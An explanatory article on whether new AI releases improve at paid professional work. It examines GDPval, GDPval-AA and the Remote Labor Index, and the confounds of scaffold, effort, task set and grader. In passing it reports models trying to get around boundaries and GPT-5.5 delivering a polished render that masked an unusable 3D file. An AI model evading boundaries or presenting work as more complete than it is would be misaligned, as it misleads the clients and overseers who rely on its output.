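# Do new AI models get better at economically valuable work with each release? The measurements and what distorts them

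## What it means to compare two releases on valuable work

A large language model is a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and, with suitable software around it, operate a computer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models. A release is a named version that customers can use, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. Developers publish test scores with nearly every release, and independent testers soon add their own. Many of these tests now use work that people are paid to do, such as legal memos, financial workbooks and product animations. Most of the scores have risen from one release to the next. It is harder to tell whether the models improved at the work by as much, because a score depends on much more than the model.

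A release can include several models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced three under one version number: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest to run. Sol also has an "ultra" mode, which makes the system work harder on a task and delegate parts of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A score for "GPT-5.6" therefore means little unless we know which model and mode produced it.

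*لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (Sullivan, 2026), an Arabic version of a Fast Company article on why releases keep coming, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in 2026 up to late September. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days after that, while OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. But many of these releases repackage an earlier flagship, often at a new price, and Sullivan found that the gap between wholly new flagships hardly changed during the year. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, for example, matches its own Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. That is an improvement for customers, but mostly not in what the best model can do.

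Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, also replace each other in the lead quickly. GPT-4 led the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results, for about a year after March 2023. No later model has led for half as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. At OpenAI's briefing for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a speaker conceded that with so many releases "it's probably getting hard to distinguish one from another" (Fortune, 2026).

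Frequent releases tend to bring small improvements, which are hard to measure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that papers present gains of 2 to 4 percentage points as meaningful advances. If a test's result moves by five points when the software around the model changes, the test cannot detect a three-point gain.

### From exam questions to paid work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The classic ones for language models were exams, such as MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the progression from these exams to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Next came SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance software projects and the payouts real clients offered for them.

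Exams had two defects. One was saturation, which occurs when top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was happening even to tests of knowledge at the limits of human skill. The other was that few people answer exam questions for a living, so nobody could say what ten more points on MMLU meant for an accountant's work.

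Economists instead track adoption, usage and output over time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) argues that these figures lag, citing electricity and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy. A benchmark of work tasks could measure progress earlier, but it only shows what a model can do with tasks that somebody has already defined and prepared, and most jobs include defining the tasks.

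### How a task gets its value

The simplest way to price a task is to multiply time by wages. Patwardhan and colleagues did this for GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals compare model work with other professionals' work:

value of a task = estimated hours to complete it × median hourly wage in the occupation

Across the 1,320 tasks in the full set, the mean value is $391 and the median is $147, with one task above $32,000. The hours and wages used to calculate these values are both imprecise. The professionals reported the hours themselves, although reviewers checked them. The median wage probably understates what the professionals would charge, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, because the professionals had 14 years of experience on average.

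When somebody has charged for a piece of work, its value doesn't have to be estimated. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, values each project at what a human professional's version cost, with a mean of $633 and a median of $200. These figures are also reported by the freelancers themselves, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the hours they reported correlate well with what they were paid, which is somewhat reassuring.

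The dollar value of the work a model completes on the Remote Labor Index is not comparable with the value on GDPval. Dividing mean value by mean time gives about $22 an hour for the Remote Labor Index and about $45 for GDPval. Part of the gap must come from the kind of work, since the Remote Labor Index leans towards design and multimedia and GDPval towards research and writing. Part comes from how the work is priced, because the Remote Labor Index uses freelancers' fees and GDPval uses US median wages.

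The third method needs no price for the task. Testers choose occupations that account for a large share of wages and treat typical tasks from those occupations as valuable. GDPval also began this way, before anyone priced its tasks. It took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. This produced 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

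Patwardhan and colleagues decided which occupations were mainly digital using O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It profiles over 900 occupations and contains more than 19,000 statements of the tasks workers do. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task in an occupation as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. The rule is mechanical, and it admitted some surprising occupations, such as concierges and recreation workers, as well as lawyers and software developers. O*NET also suits long-term occupations better than one-off commissions. Mazeika and colleagues tried it, found the fit poor, and used the job categories of the freelance marketplace Upwork instead.

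Membership of an occupation is the loosest of these tests of value. A corporate lawyer's time is expensive, but the tasks that lawyers invent for a benchmark need not resemble their ordinary work. For example, APEX-Agents is a benchmark from the company Mercor with tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made the tasks differ from normal work. Wages, fees and occupations also all reflect the price of the worker's time, which may be much more or much less than the finished work was worth to the client.

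### Kinds of score

Once a model has done the tasks, graders turn the results into a number. Four kinds are common in tests of paid work.

| Score | Definition | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-or-tie rate | Share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's work better than, or as good as, a professional's | GPT-5.2 Pro: 74% on GDPval, February 2026 | Absolute |
| Automation rate | Share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's | Best system at launch: 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | Absolute |
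| Pass rate | Share of attempts that meet every requirement set for a task | Claude Opus 4.6: 30% on APEX-Agents, February 2026 | Absolute |
| Elo rating | Score computed from head-to-head results between models | A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison | Relative |

An absolute score measures a model against a standard outside the group of models, so it doesn't change when a new model comes out. For the win-or-tie rate and the automation rate, that standard is a human's finished work. GDPval's graders choose the better deliverable, often weighing structure, style and format along with correctness. Remote Labor Index evaluators instead decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned job. For a pass rate, the standard is usually a rubric, a written checklist of what a correct piece of work must contain. An AI judge, a model that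 grades in place of a person, often does the checking.

The way ties are counted can change the size of the gap between two models. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting won 50% and tied 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten percentage points on wins alone, but by only three when ties are included. Brand and Burnham prefer the combined figure because on some tasks the professional's version leaves little room for improvement.

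Elo ratings, which come from chess, are meaningful only relative to each other. If one model leads another by *D* points, its odds of winning a comparison are 10^(*D*/400) to 1, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would not change these odds. Mazeika and colleagues include the human professionals as a contestant and fix their rating at 1,000, so that a model's rating shows how far it is from the professional standard. Other Elo tables have no such anchor. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models' outputs with each other and no human work is included. If a release gained 100 points there, readers would know that it beats its predecessor about 64% of the time, but not whether a client would accept either model's work.

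### What a score belongs to

None of these numbers describes a model alone. Five things go into each of them:

- the model;
- the scaffold, or harness: the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns;
- the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before and while it acts;
- the task set, including how much background each task supplies;
- the grader, whether a professional, an AI judge with a rubric, or an AI judge comparing two outputs.

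If *S* stands for the score, then *S*(model, scaffold, effort, tasks, grader) is the full description, and the quantity of interest is

*S*(new model, scaffold, effort, tasks, grader) − *S*(old model, scaffold, effort, tasks, grader).

The difference measures the model only if the last four entries are the same in both terms. If one of them also changed, it is a confound, something other than the model that could explain the result.

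The scaffold, reasoning effort, task set and grader can each vary without any announcement. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Changing the reasoning effort can change the quality of the output even when the model's name and the scaffold's code stay the same, according to *Position* (2026). Task sets shrink for practical reasons. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in another coding benchmark when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Epoch AI. Graders also disagree. GDPval's experimental AI judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

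The scaffold does not always matter this much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran models through several scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A change of scaffold is therefore a reason to check a comparison, but not enough on its own to reject it.

Holding the four fixed is also hard. Developers may train a model on particular conventions for using tools, so the same scaffold can suit one release better than another. A scaffold can also do so much of the task that it hides differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a setup in which the software takes every critical step and the model only fills in templates, so different models get tied scores. Effort settings may not match either, because developers don't have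 to make "high" on a new release use the same amount of computation as "high" on the old one.

Testers therefore have to decide what they want to know. Epoch AI advises using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best models can do. The second aim requires elicitation, which means setting a model up so that a test shows its full ability, and the best setup may differ for every release. A standard scaffold comes closer to isolating the model, while a tailored one comes closer to what a customer gets by upgrading. Either approach can give a fair comparison, but a chart that gives the old release the standard scaffold and the new one a tailored setup does not.

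### Ability and personality

Even with everything else fixed, a new model can differ from the old one in personality as well as ability. A model's personality means its habits of expression and conduct, such as caution, honesty, persistence or wordiness. The term implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

Developers change a model's ability and personality together, and they advertise both changes. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports Anthropic's claims that Opus 5.5 is better at financial analysis, that its writing is easier to understand, and that it tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than past models. Graders can notice a model's habits. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files in GDPval but warned that experts might still recognise the source, because OpenAI's models often used em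 dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself.

Users do not always prefer the more able model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many complained that the new model was flat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued things about the old model, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *When Announcements Replace Innovation*). If a release wins more comparisons because its prose is smoother or because it refuses fewer requests, the gain can be mistaken for greater skill, which makes personality a confound. On another view, personality is part of the product and the test should measure it, since a clear memo is worth more to a customer than a muddled one with the same facts.

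## Experts compare model work with professional work: GDPval

OpenAI launched GDPval, which compares models' work with professionals' work, in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. OpenAI also reported GDPval scores when it launched GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the benchmark covers about two years of the company's releases.

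### How OpenAI built the tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations, five from each of nine sectors except retail trade, which has four. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, so pharmacists and private detectives appear under retail trade. Registered nurses met the 60% threshold for digital tasks, a threshold OpenAI calls a starting point. The benchmark therefore includes nursing, but only the parts a nurse could do at a computer, such as writing a care plan.

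The task writers had all worked in their occupations for at least four years. OpenAI interviewed them by video, checked their backgrounds, and gave them training and a quiz. It accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each writer turned work from their own career into a request and a deliverable (the finished product). About two thirds of the tasks need reference files, such as price lists or field reports.

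OpenAI's models screened each task for obvious problems, such as taking only five minutes. A generalist then checked the task against the project's rules. Someone from the occupation judged whether it was typical and whether a colleague could complete it, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Tasks went through five human reviews on average. The process produced 30 tasks per occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in total, and the paper's scores come from these.

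Patwardhan and colleagues write that a task takes a professional seven hours on average, but the means in their summary tables are 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the public tasks. A few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, raise the means. The median is four hours for the full set and five for the public tasks, so a typical GDPval task is about half a day's work.

The public tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks counted in the paper. Each occupation has five public tasks, so a model's score for lawyers or accountants alone means little.

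### One task from request to verdict

Brand and Burnham summarise a typical task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The files include the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. The quote must meet certain World Health Organization standards, which the account manager has to find on the web. The deliverable is an Excel file.

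The professional who wrote the task has already produced one version. The model gets the same request and files, cannot ask questions, and produces its own version three times, starting from scratch each time. OpenAI gives the unlabelled versions to another professional from the same occupation, who judges whether the model's version fulfils the request better than the task writer's, equally well, or worse, and writes down the reasons.

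Three graders judge each of the model's three attempts at a task, which makes nine verdicts per task. If the model won four and tied two, it would score 6/9, or 67%, on that task. The win-or-tie rate is the average of these scores. With 220 tasks, each model receives 1,980 verdicts. A comparison takes over an hour, and graders needed 109 minutes on average the first time they saw a task. Even at one hour each, 1,980 comparisons would take one person most of a working year, although a grader can rank several deliverables in one sitting. Other testers use AI judges mainly because expert grading takes so long.

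In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written reasons by type of failure. Factual errors appeared in only 2% to 3% of each model's samples. Missing content, missing files and bad formatting were more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of samples, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5, while GPT-5 had broken formatting in 5.1%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.1. A new release could therefore gain several points by reliably attaching the right files and formatting them properly, without knowing more about accounting or law. Clients would value that too, but it is a different kind of progress from better judgement.

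### The scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

The table lists the scores OpenAI published between September 2025 and April 2026. The scores published after the paper come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT‑5.2 launched on 11 December 2025, GPT‑5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and GPT‑5.5 on 23 April 2026.

| Model | Score published | Win-or-tie rate | Setting | Graders |
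|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% | Web search and code tools | Human experts |
| o4-mini | September 2025 | 29.1% | Web search and code tools | Human experts |
| o3 | September 2025 | 35.2% | Web search and code tools | Human experts |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% | High effort, same tools | Human experts |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | Claude's web app | Human experts |
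| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | Heavy effort | Human experts |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | Not given | Probably human experts |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 70.9% | Not given | Not named |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Xhigh effort | Not named |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% | Not given | Not named |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Xhigh effort | Not named |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% | Xhigh effort | Not named |
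| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not given | Not named |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not given | Not named |

The first four figures very probably include ties, although the paper calls them win rates. GPT-5's 39.0% is almost identical to the 38.8% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI later reported for it.

The share of comparisons that the model won or tied rose 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the largest jump between neighbouring OpenAI flagships, but more than half of that rise came from ties. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 clearly beat the professional in 35.5% of comparisons, which leaves about 3% for ties. GPT-5.2 won 49.8% and tied 21%, so clear wins rose by 14 points and ties by 18. A third figure, labelled "no ties", rose by 24 points. GPT-5.2 is well ahead on all three measures, but reading "wins or ties" as "wins" more than doubles the apparent gain.

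The set-up changed as well. GPT-5.2 had new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at "heavy" effort (Brand and Burnham list the run as xhigh) and GPT-5.4 at xhigh, which OpenAI describes as slightly higher. Extra thinking could explain part of the 12-point gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but probably not most of it, because raising GPT-5 from low to high effort had added only about six points. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding release, scored the same as GPT-5.2.

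Comparisons between companies are even less exact. For the original test, OpenAI ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their public apps but gave its own models a prepared set of tools and software packages. Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by almost nine points, but this was partly a comparison of products rather than models. Much of Claude's advantage came from slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 did better on plain text.

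Human experts graded all the models in the paper, and OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's 70.9% to "expert human judges". OpenAI doesn't name the graders alongside the scores in its announcements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It may well have kept using experts, but if it switched to an AI judge, the last two steps in the series would reflect a change of grader as well as a change of model.

By April 2026 the differences between OpenAI's best models had become too small to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points above GPT-5.4, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.3 points either way, if OpenAI still collected 1,980 verdicts per model and we treat them as independent. OpenAI sells its Pro models for the most demanding work. GPT-5.2 Pro had led the standard GPT-5.2 by three points, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro both scored below their standard versions. Perhaps the Pro models' additional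 computation doesn't help with half-day tasks, or perhaps graders can no longer tell these models apart.

### Whether the improvement is linear

Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that frontier models improved "roughly linearly over time" on GDPval. Their evidence is a chart of OpenAI's frontier models on the public tasks. It leaves out other developers' models, even though a Claude model had the highest score. OpenAI dates the start of the trend to spring 2024, with GPT-4o, and the end to summer 2025, with GPT-5. The score rose from 12.5% to 39.0%, a factor of 3.1, which OpenAI's launch post describes as more than a doubling in one place and more than a tripling in another.

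The later scores don't follow the earlier linear trend. A rise of 26.5 points in about 15 months is 1.8 points a month, which would have put OpenAI's best model at about 46% in December 2025, but GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%. GPT-5.4 added 12 points in the next three months, and GPT-5.5 added two in the seven weeks after that. A percentage can't keep rising in a straight line because it can't exceed 100, so some researchers instead fit trends to the log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, which has no upper limit.

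### What a higher win rate saves

The paper also converts win rates into working time. Suppose a professional lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model's version is not good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its output, *w* the win rate and *H* the time the professional would need alone. On the public tasks *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. The model saves time only if *w* × *H* is larger than *M* + *R*. Since *M* was only a few minutes for the models in the paper, the win rate has to exceed roughly 27%.

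GPT-4o, at 12.5%, fell well short. A professional who tried it first would have worked at 0.87 times their normal speed. With o4-mini they would have roughly broken even (1.02 times), and with GPT-5 they would have gained a little (1.12 times). OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 produced its work more than 11 times as fast as the experts. Putting that speed and its 70.9% into the same formula gives about 1.5 times normal speed. These gains are much smaller than the hundredfold speed-up in OpenAI's 2025 launch post, a figure that leaves out human review.

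Reviewing also limits how much time better models can save. Even if a model won every comparison and took no time, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking its work, and would be 3.7 times as fast as before. The formula underestimates the benefit of using a model when it treats every losing deliverable as useless, but it also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes the benefit look larger.

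Many of the model deliverables that lost to the human version were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losses to other experts, who most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including around 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's version was better.

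### How far the graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the experts' 71% agreement with each other by scoring each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|, where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are their scores for the same sample. Identical verdicts therefore count as 1, a tie against a preference as 0.5, and opposite verdicts as 0. Two graders who chose between the model and the human by coin toss would average 50% agreement.

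Averaging over many verdicts removes much of this noise, but disagreement can also pull scores toward 50%. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert finds the answer with probability *q*, then two experts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 71% implies that *q* is about 0.82. Under these assumptions, a model whose work was always better would win only 82% of its comparisons. This is not a firm limit, because real experts also differ in taste and counting ties raises the maximum score. Still, scores of 83% and 85% may be close to the highest this kind of grading can produce, which would help explain why the series flattened.

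OpenAI built its automated grader from GPT-5. The grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Coin tossing would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. The grader cannot reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks. The reasons include its lack of internet access and its difficulty with sounds other than speech.

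The automated grader also agreed with the experts less when it judged OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own outputs. A grader with that bias could make successive OpenAI releases look better than they are, so it matters who graded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI still recommends human experts and does not treat the automated grader as a full substitute for them.

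### OpenAI changes the test

GPT-5.5's 84.9% is the last original GDPval score in these announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it instead reported ratings from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, promises "a step change in professional work", but its results tables contain neither version. Its professional tests include AutomationBench and OpenAI's internal design and data science tasks.

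Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results on GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of long, complex workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch to 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer output tokens, the small units of text that a model writes. Its gain therefore cannot come simply from longer output. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model, scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol.

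The 6.2-point gain can't be added to GPT-5.5's 84.9% on the original test, because the new tasks are different and probably harder, and a point on one test doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on the other. To connect the two series, OpenAI would need to publish scores for the same model on both tests, but GPT-6 Astra's launch included no score on the original. The new version should be better at separating strong models, since GPT-5.5 was already within about 15 points of the maximum on the old one, but outsiders can't rerun it because it is internal to OpenAI.

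Patwardhan and colleagues had expected to avoid this problem. They described GDPval as having no upper limit, because OpenAI could replace the professionals' deliverables with the work of increasingly strong models and keep measuring win rates. The tasks would have stayed the same, but the new win rates would not have been comparable with the old ones, because a 60% win rate against GPT-5.5 is a different achievement from a 60% win rate against a human accountant.

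### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA from the 220 public tasks. As of February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, it ran every model in the same scaffold and used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The shared scaffold removes a confound that affects OpenAI's comparisons of different companies' models, and the AI judge makes it affordable to test many releases.

Rewritten as an expected share of wins, the Elo odds for a lead of *D* points become

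1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

OpenAI published ratings from the second version, GDPval-AA v2, when it launched GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,493.7, a difference of 254.1 points. Sol's expected share against GPT-5.5 is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−254.1/400)), or about 81%.

| Comparison on GDPval-AA v2, July 2026 | Rating difference | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8 | 52% |
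| GPT-5.6 Luna over GPT-5.5 | 98.1 | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol over GPT-5.5 | 254.1 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 531.4 | 96% |

Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, should beat the previous flagship in nearly two out of three comparisons. This is striking for a single release, but it measures how often the judge prefers Luna's work, not how much better the work is. A judge that consistently prefers clearer headings would produce a large Elo difference from a small difference in quality.

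The ratings also can't show how the models compare with professionals, because they include no human work. The published ratings are equally consistent with professionals' deliverables earning a rating of 1,400 or 2,000. At 1,400, Sol would be expected to beat the professionals 88% of the time and GPT-5.5 63%. At 2,000, those figures would fall to 19% and 5%.

The two tests can also differ widely on the size of the gap between two models. In April, OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates against professionals of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Converting these rates to Elo, and ignoring the complication of ties, puts GPT-5.5 about 300 points above the professionals and Gemini about 125 above them, a gap of 175 points. GPT-5.5 also leads the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA v2, but by 531 points, about three times as much. This may be because the scaffold suits Gemini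 badly or because an AI judge is more consistent in its preferences than a panel of human experts, but the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

### What the tasks leave out

In every GDPval task, the model receives one request and submits one answer, with no questions, feedback or second draft. The request also supplies nearly all the background. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants before they start. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who talks to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

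Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the background matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. They removed hints such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also excludes work that depends on private data, specialised company software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues. Among the tasks it includes, models won most often on those that take a professional under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer.

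Developers can also train models to do better on GDPval. OpenAI tested this with an experimental version of GPT-5, and its performance improved. The requests and reference files for the public tasks are free to download, so any developer could do the same. Such training may make a model more useful at work, but it may also raise the score by more than the model's work improves.

Some tasks get easier for newer models as time passes. Over half of the tasks involve research on the live web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written from a point of view that is now in the past. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though those months were still to come. A model tested later can look up what happened. In the public set, 5% is about 11 tasks. If hindsight raised a model's win-or-tie rate on them from 50% to 100%, its total score would rise by 2.5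 points, more than the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Tasks can also get harder with age because web pages disappear, but Brand and Burnham found only two public tasks with broken sources.

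## Paid freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

On GDPval, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons with professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, it completed 6 of 240 freelance projects (2.5%). The freelance projects take more than twice as long as GDPval's tasks, and a project counts as completed only if a client would accept the model's work.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, launched the index in October 2025. By July 2026 the top score had risen more than sixfold, but the testers had also changed how they ran the models.

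### Where the projects come from

Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there, and paid them about $41 for each sample of past work. This brought in 550 projects. The team checked and cleaned the collection in several rounds and added some projects from elsewhere, such as digital work they found online and used with permission. The final collection has 240 projects.

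Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the version the professional made. Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work and $143,991 in fees. The median project took 11.5 hours, the mean was 28.9, and the longest took 450. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including animation, computer-aided design (CAD), architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis.

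An agent that scores 2.5% can do 2.5% of the projects in this benchmark, but the share of all freelance work it could do might be quite different. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client, working in a team or doing physical labour, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the benchmark easier than freelancing. But the researchers also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the benchmark harder.

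Only ten of the index's 240 projects are public. Because developers can't train on the other 230, a rising score is somewhat easier to trust than one on GDPval, whose public tasks they can train on.

### Whether a client would accept the work

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the professional's version and then the AI's, and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's version is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
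2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall than the professional's version.

Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3. Evaluators are told to set aside their own taste and judge the work as the client would. The AI's version is allowed small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

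At launch the evaluations took 11 minutes on average, compared with 109 minutes for a GDPval grader seeing a task for the first time. They were quick because most of the AI work had obvious faults, and evaluators could stop once they found a fatal one. About 46% of the deliverables were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes.

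The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators could still have disagreed often about the few deliverables that came close to being accepted.

Two other checks are more useful. The researchers reviewed every success by hand, which was feasible because there were so few. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. A sample of 50 can't rule out a small error rate, and Mazeika and colleagues put the upper limit at 5.8%. At that rate, evaluators would have wrongly rejected about 14 of 240 projects, more than twice as many as the best agent completed at launch.

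### A floor plan and a false render

One client wanted to redesign an apartment. The input was a scanned cadastral plan (the official drawing from a property register), site photos and some extra measurements. The client asked for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images (renders) and the 3D files used to make them. The client also asked for a clean CAD tracing of the plan and six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, although the original plan was metric. For the chosen layout, the client wanted separate drawings of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation.

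*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update to the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was nearly done, even though the 3D file was unusable.

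Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. Fable 5's were the best of the three, but a client still would not have accepted them as finished work. The same happened on a jewellery project, where the client wanted an engagement ring remodelled around a stone of a different cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its prongs were crudely rounded.

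The automation rate counts all of these as failures, so it misses any improvement that still leaves the work below what a client would accept. The launch paper also reported Elo ratings, which capture such improvement by comparing agents with each other. The professionals' rating was fixed at 1,000. Manus, an agent from the company Butterfly Effect, scored 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. At those ratings, Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini, although both failed on nearly every project.

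### The scores by release

The table combines scores from the July update and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Scale Labs says the scores count only the 230 private projects, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Release | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | Launch |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | Launch |
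| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | Launch |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 | Launch |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 | Before July 2026 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 2.5% | 6 | Before July 2026 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 | Before July 2026 |
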